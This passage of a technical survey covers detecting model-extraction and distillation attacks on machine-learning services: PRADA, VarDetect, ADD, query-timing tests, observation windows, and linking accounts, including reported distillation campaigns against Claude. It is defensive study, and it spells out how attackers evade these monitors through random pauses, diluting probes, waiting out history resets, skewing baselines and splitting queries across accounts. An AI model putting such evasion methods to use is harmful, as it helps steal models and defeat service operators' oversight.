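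PRADA missed the targeted variant on signs at two of the three thresholds because the attack's large steps produced distances that are normal for sign photographs. With the threshold raised to 0.94, PRADA detected it after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly while driving towards it. An operator with such customers can't use the stricter setting, so the right threshold depends on the customers as well as the model.

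PRADA can also miss attacks that use random inputs. Juuti and colleagues counted clients who sent random pixels as honest, and the distances between random images are close to normally distributed. An attacker who sends random inputs to a logistic regression and solves for its weights would probably raise no alarm. The 5,000 random queries that preceded the line search would be more than enough to solve for them.

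Adaptive attackers, who know how the detector works, can also evade it. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes 3 to 10 times as many extra queries as the attack itself. They call this a lower bound because they calculated the distances an attacker would need but did not produce inputs with those distances. The targeted variant did not need these extra queries at the two lower thresholds.

Mei and colleagues retested PRADA on attackers who send unaltered pictures from another collection. When set to pass 95% of ordinary queries, PRADA also passed about 95% of attack queries in three of the five tests that used the target's own test images as ordinary traffic. Flagging 5% of all queries at random would do as well. The original results still stand, because Mei and colleagues left out attacks that step towards the boundary. The retest confirms that the spacing between queries reveals altered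 inputs but is a poor signal of theft that uses natural ones.

### Looking for near-duplicates

Most searches for the boundary, including bisection, end with nearly identical inputs. But ordinary customers also send near-duplicates, such as video frames, repeated uploads and the road-sign photographs that PRADA handled poorly.

Labels can help distinguish probing from innocent repeats. If two nearly identical inputs get the same label, the customer may just have sent the same picture twice. If they get different labels, the boundary lies between them. PRADA doesn't use this information because it compares each query only with earlier ones of the same class. In the loan example, the lender refuses the sixth query, an income of 39.53, and approves the seventh, 40.23. PRADA would compare the seventh with the nearest approved income, 40.94, and record a distance of 0.70. It would not record that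 the label changed between the sixth and seventh queries, which are just as close together.

An operator could also record the distance from each query to the nearest earlier query with a different label. An applicant who wants to know what income would qualify them might produce one small distance. An attacker recovering a linear model with 100 features would produce about 100 small distances, at widely separated points in the input space. This difference follows from how the attacks work, but an operator should test it on real traffic before relying on it.

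Comparing every query with every earlier one becomes slow on a busy account. Quiring and colleagues mention locality-sensitive hashing, a solution used in watermarking. It usually gives similar inputs the same short code, so the operator only needs to look for repeated codes. They also mention a watermarking method for detecting line searches. They think both could work for classifiers but tested neither.

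Pixel distance can be misleading for pictures because a small crop or shift changes many pixels. Mei and colleagues suggest comparing the features that the target computes just before its final classification step. Altered versions of one picture should have similar features, so an unusually large number of similar feature vectors would be suspicious.

Near-duplicates reveal little about a line search that the attacker runs on their own copy, and nothing about active learning with unaltered photographs.

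### Comparing queries with the expected inputs

An account can also stand out because its inputs don't resemble what the model was built for. The two methods below compare a short window of each account's recent queries, taken as a whole, with the training data, so a few odd inputs from an honest customer don't cause an alarm.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) present a detector called VarDetect in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called its code, and then tries to reconstruct the picture from that code. The operator trains the autoencoder on the target model's training pictures and on the same pictures mixed with random noise. Training pulls the codes of clean pictures towards 0 and those of noisy ones towards 5. The operator doesn't need examples of real attacks to train it.

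VarDetect then compares the codes of an account's last 100 queries with those of the training pictures. The measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity k between two codes, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k within the account + average k within the training data − 2 × average k between the two

Suppose each code is a single number, all training pictures have the code 0, and all the account's queries have the code 5. The similarity within each group is 1. If the similarity between 0 and 5 is 0.61, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.78, and the discrepancy is its square root, about 0.88. If the account's codes were also 0, the discrepancy would be zero.

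Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on three image classification tasks, covering clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Some honest customers sent ordinary test pictures, and others sent pictures from classes the model had never seen, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. The attackers sent random pixels, altered natural pictures or unrelated photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, every attacker triggered an alarm on all three tasks and no honest customer did. At 0.25, honest customers who sent unseen classes also triggered alarms on two tasks. At 1.0, the attacker who sent unrelated photographs went undetected on two tasks.

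When Pal and colleagues blocked attackers at the first alarm, the result depended heavily on the kind of attack. Each attacker had a budget of 100,000 queries, and the table gives the copy's accuracy:

| Task | Gradient steps, no defence | Gradient steps, blocked | Unrelated photographs, no defence | Unrelated photographs, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 84.7% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 12.2% |
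| Traffic signs | 90.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% | 6.7% |
| House numbers | 71.1% | 41.4% | 92.6% | 15.7% |

VarDetect was much less effective against the attack that steps towards the boundary, probably because this attack starts with natural pictures, which look like ordinary use and are also the most informative queries. The blocked attacker's copy was still useful for evasion. On clothing, 63.1% of altered pictures that fooled the copy also fooled the target, compared with 68.7% without the defence. VarDetect also missed some of the study's adaptive attackers, despite the claim in the abstract that it detects them.

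Mei and colleagues call their own detector ADD, and it forms part of the D-ADD defence. It doesn't need a separate autoencoder because it uses the target's own features. For each class, the operator stores the mean and the spread of the training pictures' features. ADD groups an account's recent queries by predicted class and measures how far each group is from the stored values:

distance = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^½)

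Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of the training features for that class, and μ_a and Σ_a are the same quantities for the account. The covariance describes how the features vary individually and together. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the training pictures of cats have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and an account's "cats" have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. ADD weights each class by its share of the window. If 12 of the last 16 queries are these cats, and the other four are dogs with a distance of 1, the score is 0.75 × 4.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.44. A high score suggests an attack.

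The weighting makes ADD more tolerant of customers who use only a few of the model's classes. Mei and colleagues also tried comparing all queries with all training data at once, but that version did badly when honest customers' queries covered only a few classes.

They compared the detectors on several kinds of ordinary traffic. The table gives the share of attack queries that passed when 95% of ordinary queries also did, so lower is better:

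| Target's training data | Ordinary queries | Attack queries | Low confidence | PRADA | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Test images | Clothing | 5% | 96% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Test images | Digits | 91% | 95% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | CIFAR-100 | 34% | 96% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Test images | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 70% | 11% |
| Flowers | Test images | Indoor scenes | 51% | 18% | 0% |
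| MNIST digits | Digits from another source | Clothing | 57% | 100% | 8% |
| MNIST digits | Three digits from that source | Clothing | 58% | 25% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar pictures, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 58% | 49% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar pictures, three classes | CIFAR-100 | 58% | 20% | 2% |

ADD did best in every test. It used windows of 8 to 32 queries, except for CIFAR-100, where it needed 256. Storing 64 queries of 256 features each takes only 64 kilobytes, and the whole defence adds less than five milliseconds per query. When the service answered suspicious queries with random labels, the accuracy of one attacker's CIFAR-10 copy fell from 87.1% to 10.3%, about the same as guessing.

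These results are impressive, but they concern attackers whose pictures are less similar in meaning to the training data than honest users' pictures. Mei and colleagues state that their method assumes this difference. They left out attacks that step towards the boundary because the resulting copies are less accurate. That is reasonable if the operator is worried about a rival product, but an attacker preparing to evade the target may not need an accurate copy.

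It is hard to predict how ADD would handle such an attack. Mei and colleagues expect the target's features to change little when a picture's background or resolution changes, which helps honest customers. ADD might then still treat a slightly altered picture of a cat as a cat. But an alteration that brings the picture close to another class must change the features enough to affect the scores. An operator would have to test this on the target model.

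### Estimating how much the answers reveal

An operator can also estimate how good a copy someone could already make from an account's queries and the answers it received. This avoids guessing how an attacker would choose queries. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) proposes two such estimates for decision trees.

A monitor trains its own decision tree on the account's queries and the model's answers. It then checks how well this tree sorts labelled examples supplied by the model's owner. The measure is information gain, the average number of bits of uncertainty about an example's label that the tree removes. The monitor divides this gain by that of the owner's tree and expresses the result as a percentage.

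For example, if four of eight applicants should be approved and four refused, the uncertainty before sorting is 1 bit per applicant. If the account's tree sorts them into two leaves of four, each with three applicants of one kind and one of the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits, so the gain is 0.19 bits. If the owner's tree separates the applicants perfectly, its gain is 1 bit and the estimate is 19%. The account's tree still gets six of the eight right, so the percentage does not measure the copy's accuracy.

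The second estimate measures coverage. For each leaf of the target's tree, the monitor keeps the smallest box that contains all the account's queries in that leaf. It compares the volume of these boxes with the total volume of each class, then weights the classes by how common they are. If a leaf covers incomes from 40 to 100 and debts from 0 to 10, and the account's queries there range from 50 to 80 and from 2 to 8, the box covers 30% of the leaf (180 of 600 units).

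Two queries at opposite corners would count as covering the whole leaf, which is correct when the service tells customers which leaf produced each answer, as BigML did. A leaf is a box, so if both corners belong to it, everything between them does too. If the service returns only "approve", another leaf could lie between the corners, which would make the estimate too high.

The percentage can also look deceptively low when there are many features. An account that covers 90% of the range of each of ten features covers only 35% of the volume. The method doesn't work for categorical features, because they have no volume.

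Kesarwani and colleagues tested both estimates on trees hosted by BigML, using random queries and Tramèr and colleagues' tree attack. Both estimates generally rose as the attacker's copy improved. In the tree attack, the first estimate at first exceeded the copy's accuracy, because the monitor's tree learned from queries that the attacker used only to find thresholds. The coverage estimate followed the copy's accuracy more closely. The method can also combine queries from several accounts that may be working together.

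They simulated no honest customers, so their results include no false-alarm rate. A busy customer with varied inputs would probably get a high score, so Juuti and colleagues' concern about customers who explore widely is justified here. But the warning wouldn't be entirely false, since that customer's records would be enough to make a good copy of the model. It is best to treat a high score as a measure of exposure and look for evidence of intent elsewhere.

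For neural networks, Kesarwani and colleagues suggested that the monitor could use stand-in models, but left this for future work. An operator could occasionally train a copy on a large account's query history and measure how closely it agrees with the target model. Low agreement would be only partly reassuring, because the attacker might have more data or better training settings, which made a large difference in Juuti and colleagues' digit experiment.

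### Choosing signals for a service

The signals worth computing depend on the model and on which attacks would do the most harm. This table compares the signals across the main kinds of attack. The middle column is based on published tests, but some entries in the last column are inferred from how the signals work.

| Attack | Signals that responded in tests | Signals likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
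| Searching for the thresholds of a decision tree | Count near the leaf edges, estimate of what the answers reveal | Comparison with expected inputs, if all values are realistic |
| Gradient steps from natural pictures | Spacing, comparison with expected inputs | Count near the target's boundary, while the copy is still poor |
| Line search from random pixels | Spacing, comparison with expected inputs | Spacing, during the random phase |
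| Random inputs to a decision tree | Estimate of what the answers reveal | Spacing |
| Unaltered pictures of other subjects | Comparison with expected inputs | Spacing, near-duplicates |
| Pictures like the training data | None | All except the estimate of what the answers reveal |

For a decision tree or linear model, an operator can start with the count of queries near the boundary and an estimate of what the answers reveal, since both take little computation when the operator has the model. For an image classifier, it makes sense to use both query spacing and a comparison with expected inputs, since they detect different attacks. However, each additional signal adds false alarms. If three signals each flag 1% of honest accounts, an operator who acts on any one of them could flag up to 3%.

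A cautious operator might therefore use one signal to flag accounts and another to confirm the suspicion. For example, unusual spacing could prompt a search for near-duplicates with different labels. None of these signals uses the queries' arrival times, which can provide separate evidence.

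## How deadlines and rate limits make probing visible

The timing of queries is more useful as evidence when the attacker is in a hurry. An attacker with unlimited time could send a few queries near the boundary each month, mixed with ordinary ones, and look just like a customer with occasional borderline cases. An attacker with a deadline can't spread the queries out that much, and a rate limit leaves fewer ways to finish on time.

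### What limits the attacker's time

A copy loses value over time because the operator may retrain the target, which moves the boundary. If retraining moves the loan model's cut-off from 40 to 43, boundary points collected before and after the change come from two different models, and a copy built from both will match neither. An attacker who wants to get past a fraud filter has to finish before its next update. A thief who wants to build a rival product may have longer, since a copy of last year's model can still work well enough.

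The provider's rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time, and limits vary widely. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, one account could send 102,400 queries, the size of Juuti and colleagues' attacks on the digit model, in 57 minutes, and could finish the 2,000-query attack on a linear model with 100 features in just over a minute. The smaller attack would take 33 minutes at 60 queries a minute and 20 days at 100 a day. A limit that only protects the servers from overload therefore does little against small attacks, while a daily cap can stretch them over weeks.

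Many attackers also have to wait for one answer before they can choose the next query. Bisection needs about 20 answers in a row for each boundary point, so finding 100 points takes about 2,000 queries. If the service takes half a second per answer, as BigML did in 2016, sending them one after another takes about 17 minutes. But the 100 searches are largely independent, and running them in parallel takes only 20 rounds, or about ten seconds. Training a copy involves even fewer pauses, because the attacker sends a large batch in each round. Juuti and colleagues ran the original gradient attack on digits in an average of 4.5 minutes, including all queries and training but excluding network delays. Waiting therefore rarely determines how long an attack takes, but it does leave a pattern in the log.

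### Speed, accounts and focus

The total number of queries in an attack is the number of accounts, times the queries each account sends per day, times the number of days. An attacker with a fixed deadline can send faster, use more accounts, or manage with fewer queries by placing them closer to the boundary. Each choice leaves a different trace:

| Choice | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|
| Send faster | Long runs at the rate limit, with regular gaps between requests |
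| Use more accounts | Several accounts with related inputs or linked timing |
| Send fewer queries, closer to the boundary | A high share of boundary queries in one account |
| Take longer | Fewer suspicious queries per day |

Only patience leaves a fainter trace, and the deadline limits how patient the attacker can be. If each account may send 200 queries a day, an attack of 102,400 queries needs this many accounts:

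| Time available | Accounts needed |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 256 |
| 7 days | 74 |
| 30 days | 18 |
| 1 year | 2 |
| 512 days | 1 |

In the model with a single threshold, locating the cut-off to within a millionth takes 20 queries by bisection and roughly two million at random. At 200 queries a day, the random search would take one account 27 years. An attacker who has a month and can't open more accounts therefore has to search efficiently, which means sending queries closer and closer to the boundary.

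A tight limit also changes which attack works best. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make pictures that the target is unsure about. With 2,000 queries and only labels in return, its copy of a house-number classifier agreed with the target 52.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% for an attack that trains its own image generator from scratch. With 100,000 queries, the other attack was slightly ahead, at 94.1% to 92.4%. At 200 queries a day, one account would need 10 days to send 2,000 queries and 500 days to send 100,000. Part of *DiMEx*'s early advantage comes from the ready-made generator, which produces realistic pictures from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how much choosing pictures the target is unsure about contributed.

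No published experiment appears to have varied a deadline or rate limit and measured how well a detector recognises boundary probing, so the claim that time pressure makes probing visible rests on argument and arithmetic. The closest tests measure how many extra queries an attacker needs to stay hidden. Under a rate limit, sending those queries takes more days or more accounts.

In one such test, Pal and colleagues let attackers mix their queries with ordinary pictures. VarDetect caught nearly all the attackers when their attack queries made up 15% of an account's traffic, but on the clothing model it missed them at 5%. At 5%, an attack of 102,400 queries grows to about two million queries in total, including the ordinary pictures. With a limit of 200 queries a day per account, finishing in 30 days would take 342 accounts instead of 18. The detection threshold is 0.25 in the paper's main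 text but 0.5 in its appendix, and the lower setting raises more false alarms.

Evading PRADA can slow an attack just as much. Juuti and colleagues calculated that a gradient attack of 1,600 queries on the digit model would need at least 14,274 more to avoid detection. At 200 queries a day, one account would take at least 79 days instead of 8.

One paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), measured how rate limits affect evasion, although for language models. It studied attackers who tie each of their programs to a single account so that timing doesn't link the accounts. With loose limits, this didn't reduce their throughput. When the limits were tight and the attacker could run few programs at once, it cut throughput to between 55% and 61% of what it would otherwise have been, so a 30-day campaign would take 49 to 55 days. Proof of work,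 which makes a client spend computing time on each query, can also slow an attacker.

### How many queries detection takes

Suppose 5% of an ordinary account's queries fall near the decision boundary, compared with 50% of a probing account's. An operator can keep a running score for each account. Each query near the boundary adds ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30, and each other query adds ln(0.5/0.95) = −0.64. On average, the score rises by 0.83 per query if the account is probing and falls by about 0.49 if it is ordinary.

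The operator raises an alarm when an account's score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the false-alarm rate, the largest share of ordinary accounts that will ever trigger the alarm. For α = 1%, the threshold is 4.61, and an account whose score rises by 0.83 per query reaches it after about 6 queries.

The average gain per query is called the relative entropy, D. It measures how strongly a typical query from a prober points to probing rather than ordinary use:

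D = c · ln(c/p) + (1 − c) · ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

where c is the prober's share of boundary queries and p is the ordinary share. The average number of queries needed for detection is then about

ln(1/α) / D

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, uses this classical result to study language-model services. With p = 5% and α = 1%, it gives:

| Share near the boundary | D | Queries until detection | Time at 60 a minute | Time at 100 a day |
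|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.830 | 6 | 6 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| 20% | 0.140 | 33 | 33 seconds | 8 hours |
| 10% | 0.021 | 223 | 4 minutes | 2.2 days |
| 6% | 0.001 | 4,640 | 77 minutes | 46 days |

An account that sends queries slowly takes more days to detect, but not more queries. A rate limit therefore slows the attack and the collection of evidence equally. It helps the operator because the attacker gets less done before the deadline, and because someone has time to investigate an alarm before the attack is over.

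The formula also shows how much a patient attacker can gain. Over n queries, an ordinary account sends about pn near the boundary. According to Khilar's calculation, an attacker who wants to stay hidden can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

to that number. Suppose the attacker needs 2,000 queries near the boundary and the limit is 100 a day. An attacker who sends nothing else finishes in 20 days. One who stays within this bound needs about 37,500 queries in total, which takes more than a year. With a deadline of 30 days, a single account can send 3,000 queries, and only about 186 of them can be near the boundary. The attacker then has to accept a much worse copy, use more accounts or risk detection.

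These are best-case figures for the operator. No test can be faster on average, and the operator has to know the prober's share in advance to use the test in the example. An operator who doesn't know it needs somewhat more queries. With 10,000 customers, an α of 1% also means 100 false alarms. Reducing α to 0.01% doubles the number of queries needed, to about 11 for an account at 50% and 446 for one at 10%.

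A bigger problem is that the share of boundary queries varies among ordinary customers. In Quiring and colleagues' tests, it reached 20% for some simulated honest users. An account at 10% would look normal among such customers, however many queries the operator collected. A lender that sends only its doubtful applications to an outside model could trigger the alarm within minutes. The baseline p should therefore come from customers with a similar purpose or from the account's own verified history.

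### When each query depends on the last

The calculation assumes that queries are independent, so that each has the same chance of falling near the boundary regardless of the earlier queries. Bisection violates this assumption. In the loan example, the first three queries fall outside the margin around the cut-off and the next 17 fall inside it.

That is a share of 85%, for which the formula predicts detection after about 2 queries. But the score of a test tuned to that share falls by 1.85 points on each of the first three queries, to −5.54. It then rises by 2.83 on each query inside the margin and passes 4.61 only at the seventh. The delay is small here, but the formula assumes a mixture of queries in random order, so it can be wrong for a particular search.

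Dependence among ordinary queries can do more harm. Suppose a customer submits one borderline applicant, corrects the address and submits the same person again. The test set up for a share of 50% counts two boundary queries, although the customer has supplied only one borderline case. Together they add 4.61, enough to raise an alarm. An operator can reduce this problem by counting exact repeats once and by setting the threshold from whole histories of real accounts instead of the formula.

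The order of the queries is also evidence, and an operator who only counts boundary queries misses it. In a bisection for the loan cut-off, the income goes down after every "approve" and up after every "refuse". Twenty queries contain 19 such steps. If each step were equally likely to go up or down regardless of the answer, the probability of all 19 matching would be 1 in 524,288. In a list of applicants prepared in advance, the order can't depend on the answers. But a person looking for the income that would get them approved could produce the same pattern, so the operator still has to consider how many searches the account makes and how precise they are.

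### Closed-loop clients

A closed-loop client waits for each answer before it sends its next query. Khilar notes in the study of dispatchers that most scripts work this way, since a script has to receive an answer before saving it. An open-loop client sends queries without waiting for earlier answers, either on a schedule or by passing on its own users' requests as they arrive.

An operator can recognise a closed loop by logging when each answer ends as well as when each query arrives. Suppose the service takes 480, 610 and 530 milliseconds to answer three queries, and the client pauses for 20 milliseconds after each answer. The queries then arrive at irregular-looking intervals of 500, 630 and 550 milliseconds, but the gap between the end of each answer and the next query is always 20 milliseconds.

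When the rate limit is the bottleneck, a program allowed 60 queries a minute will often send one per second for as long as it runs, so its queries arrive evenly spaced. RADEP's check for unusually little variation would respond to this traffic, but also to a customer's overnight batch job.

The operator can use the same timestamps to estimate how many searches an account could be running at once. The number of parallel workers is roughly the query rate multiplied by the time each worker spends waiting for an answer and pausing before its next query. If answers take 0.5 seconds, the pause is 0.1 seconds and the account sends 10 queries a second, about six workers are active. Their queries are mixed together in the log, so the operator has to separate them, for instance by grouping inputs that lie on the same line in input space, before looking for shrinking steps.

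Attackers can hide regular gaps between queries by adding random pauses. If each answer takes half a second, an average pause of two seconds stretches a 2,000-query sequence from 17 to 83 minutes, which few attackers would mind. It stretches a sequence of 102,400 queries from 14 hours to three days. The pauses add no delay if a daily cap already makes the attacker wait longer than that. Regular timing is therefore weak evidence under a low daily limit and more useful when the attacker is in a hurry to finish.

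Closed-loop timing shows only that a program is sending the queries. It becomes evidence of probing when the content of the queries also depends on earlier answers.

### Directional drift

*DiMEx* proposes a detector that looks for this response in the order of the queries. The paper's attack uses earlier answers to choose its next pictures, so Thesia and Suthar expect the queries to move in a consistent direction, even when each picture looks ordinary.

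For each picture, the detector records the features that the target computes just before classifying it. The detector subtracts each picture's features from the next picture's to get a step vector, and averages the cosine of the angle between consecutive step vectors over a sliding window. It raises an alarm when the average is high, which means that the steps keep going in roughly the same direction.

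Thesia and Suthar tested it against their own attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They combined it with a consensus check, which flags a picture if smaller models trained on parts of the data disagree with the target about it:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Loss of accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% |
| Consensus check alone | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| Drift detector alone | 41.2% | 0.5% |
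| Both parts | 21.6% | 1.4% |

The drift detector did more than the consensus check and added only half a millisecond per query. But the test covered one attack on one dataset, and the attack's inventors also designed the defence. They don't report the per-account false-alarm rate or the window length, so an operator can't tell how often an honest customer would trigger the detector.

Thesia and Suthar also wrongly say that independent queries should give an average cosine of about 0, like a random walk. The steps in a random walk are independent, but here consecutive steps share a picture, so they are not independent even when the pictures are. With many features, three unrelated pictures tend to be about equally far apart, forming a roughly equilateral triangle. Moving from the first to the second to the third then involves a turn of about 120 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.5. An operator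 who tries this detector should measure the normal value on real traffic instead of assuming 0.

A rule that looks only for positive cosines can miss boundary searches. In the loan bisection, the steps in income are −22.5, +11.25, −5.625 and so on. Each step reverses the one before, so every cosine is −1. Other bisections contain several steps in the same direction, depending on where the boundary lies. The *DiMEx* attack sends many random variations of each promising picture, and the steps between those variations should also turn back on themselves. It is therefore unclear why the detector worked as well as it did. It would make sense to test for both unusually high and unusually low cosines, and to compare each query with its nearest earlier queries as well as the one just before it.

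### Choosing an observation window

All these checks cover a limited stretch of an account's history, called the observation window. The window's length determines which attacks a detector can find.

In the example where 5% of ordinary queries fall near the boundary, an operator who wants to flag fewer than 1% of ordinary windows has to set the alarm threshold at 8 boundary queries for a window of 50. An account that sends 10% of its queries near the boundary reaches that threshold in only about 12% of windows. For a window of 500 queries, the threshold is 38, and the same account reaches it about 97% of the time.

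A long window can hide a short burst. One bisection puts 17 queries in the margin, which is easy to see in a window of 50. In a window of 5,000 otherwise ordinary queries, it raises the expected count from 250 to 266, below the alarm threshold of about 287. *SpecGuard* (2026), which detects hidden triggers in models, describes the same trade-off and calls the window size "an assumption about the attacker's firing pattern". An operator who doesn't want to make that assumption can use a short and a long window together, with a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms.

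Detectors also differ in how much query history they need. *FDINet* (2023), which detects model extraction from distortions in the target's features, compared windows of 50 and 500 queries. Its method could identify attackers from 50 queries, while PRADA and another detector, SEAT, failed. PRADA's failure is unsurprising because it doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances.

Pooling customers' queries in one window weakens the signal further. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) considers this situation for language-model services, where attack queries may be a small part of the combined traffic. Suppose an account that sends 50% boundary queries shares a window with 19 equally active ordinary accounts. Boundary queries then make up 7.25% of the total, and detection takes about 980 queries, 49 of them from the attacker, compared with about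 6 if that account were monitored alone.

A detection window measured in hours can miss slow attackers. With a limit of 100 queries a day, a 24-hour window contains at most 100 queries from one account, fewer than the 223 needed to detect an account at 10%. A window covering the account's last 500 queries, however old they are, would contain enough evidence after a few days. Operators with lower rate limits have to keep the query history for longer.

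If a detector forgets old queries, attackers can benefit from waiting. Two studies show this for a related attack, in which someone repeatedly alters a picture until the target misclassifies it. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows which queries will trigger the detector and waits before each one until the operator has deleted the relevant history. Their most effective attack triggered 97 detections. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, avoiding all of them would take 97 × 100 hours, or just over 400 days. If the operator keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones with random inputs. That would take about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500 at 2019 prices.

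*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar strategy. Its detector stores a short fingerprint of every picture and rejects new pictures that are too similar to earlier ones. The attacker stops after each rejection and resumes when the operator clears the database. Even the fastest of five attacks needed 1,092 resets on average, which would take about three years if the operator cleared the database daily.

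Delays this long may not apply to model extraction. An attacker altering a picture has to keep submitting similar versions of it, but one copying a model can finish a boundary search in about 20 queries and start another elsewhere, so they benefit much sooner when the detector clears its history. If the history covers only a day, an attacker who spreads a search over several weeks may leave no near-duplicates for the detector to compare.

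It is reasonable to keep query history for at least as long as one account would need to complete the attack at the rate limit. An attack of 2,000 queries takes 20 days at 100 a day, and one of 102,400 queries takes 512 days at 200 a day. Many operators will have retrained the model within 512 days. Queries to the old model matter less after retraining, although they still reveal something if the new boundary is close to the old one.

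Storing query records can be cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that a user sending 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would produce 10.8 million records. At 256 numbers each, the records would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost 14 cents a month to store at 2019 prices. The researchers also point out that keeping customers' pictures longer than necessary creates privacy risks, which is a reason to store short codes instead.

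Operators can also choose which queries to keep. *MalProtect* (2023), a defence for malware classifiers, removes old queries gradually instead of wiping a full history all at once, so an attacker can't benefit from a sudden reset. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries into graphs, keeps the suspicious ones in memory and moves the rest to disk. It still resets its storage periodically, so the interval between resets should be longer than the attacks the operator is worried about.

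A patient attacker can also influence the baseline for ordinary use by sending queries during the period it covers. In Khilar's tests of language-model monitoring, a campaign that grew slowly during the calibration weeks sharply reduced every detector's detection rate, and two detectors caught almost nothing. An operator who updates the baseline every week should therefore also compare new traffic with traffic from an older period that someone has checked.

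## Linking accounts that share one extraction campaign

A rate limit usually applies to each account separately, so an attacker with a deadline can open more accounts to finish in time. Each account then sends too few of the attack's queries for a single-account detector to recognise the attack, and the operator has to work out which accounts are part of it.

### How spreading hides a boundary search

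If three accounts take turns in the loan bisection, no single account shows the steady halving. The first sends incomes of 55, 38.125 and 40.234375, the second sends 32.5 and 40.9375, and the third sends 43.75 and 39.53125. An attacker who runs many searches at once can spread the queries so that no account sends two from the same search.

Spreading queries across accounts leaves the operator fewer queries per account from which to measure the share near the boundary, though the share itself doesn't change. In the earlier example, 5% of ordinary queries fall near the boundary. An attacker who needs 2,000 boundary queries and adds enough ordinary ones to keep the share at 10% sends 20,000 queries in total, or 50 from each of 400 accounts. An alarm set at 8 boundary queries in 50 flags about 12% of these accounts, or 48. It also flags some honest customers, and it doesn't show that the 48 are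 connected or identify the other 352.

If the operator knew which 400 accounts to combine, the attack would be obvious, because together they sent 2,000 boundary queries where ordinary customers would have sent about 1,000, give or take 31. But if the operator combines them with 10,000 honest accounts of the same size, the overall share of boundary queries rises only from 5% to 5.2%, and a small change in the mix of customers could cause the same rise.

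An operator could test every pair of accounts for signs of collusion, as FDINet does with pairs of clients. However, 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly links one honest pair in a million would still produce about 50 false links.

When a boundary search is split across accounts, the operator of a classifier can look for near-duplicate queries that come from different accounts and get different labels. For example, the third account's income of 39.53 gets "refuse" and the first account's 40.23 gets "approve". A store of short fingerprints that covers all customers, like the one in Blacklight, could find such pairs with little computation. Honest customers will produce some of them too, especially if the model has few features. The pairs would be more suspicious if the same accounts kept producing them at widely separated points of the boundary. An operator would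 have to test this idea on real traffic.

### What Anthropic and the US agencies have reported

The recent evidence on distributed extraction concerns language models. Attackers use the language models' answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation, rather than to locate a decision boundary. But the way they coordinate their accounts also applies to attacks on classifiers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models' abilities. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic describes "synchronized traffic across accounts" in the DeepSeek campaign, the smallest of the three at just over 150,000 exchanges. Identical patterns, shared payment methods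 and coordinated timing suggested that the attacker was balancing load between accounts to raise throughput and avoid detection.

Anthropic also says the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

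A later Anthropic report, cited in Khilar's study of query monitoring, describes two campaigns with very different volumes per account. One ran more than 151 million exchanges in three months through over 3,500 accounts, or several hundred per account per day. Anthropic linked those accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. The other relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. A limit on each account's volume might stop the first campaign but would hardly affect the second.

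On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. The title in the NSA's announcement refers to "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" by AI companies based in China. According to CyberInsider, the agencies accuse six companies, including the three that Anthropic named, of sending millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. Khilar writes that the advisory also describes automated failover, in which the attacker's software switches to another route when one stops working.

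These claims come from the company and the agencies themselves. Anthropic has a commercial interest, and it has not published the detection methods that would let outsiders check how it linked the accounts. It also had payment details, network addresses and request metadata, so its report doesn't show that timing or content alone would have been enough. Operators should also start with these records, because a shared payment card is much easier to interpret than a statistical pattern. Linking accounts is harder when the attacker has removed such shared details.

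### Testing a whole window of traffic

One way to avoid choosing accounts is to test all the traffic in a window at once. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, which appeared in June 2026, does this for language models:

1. An encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
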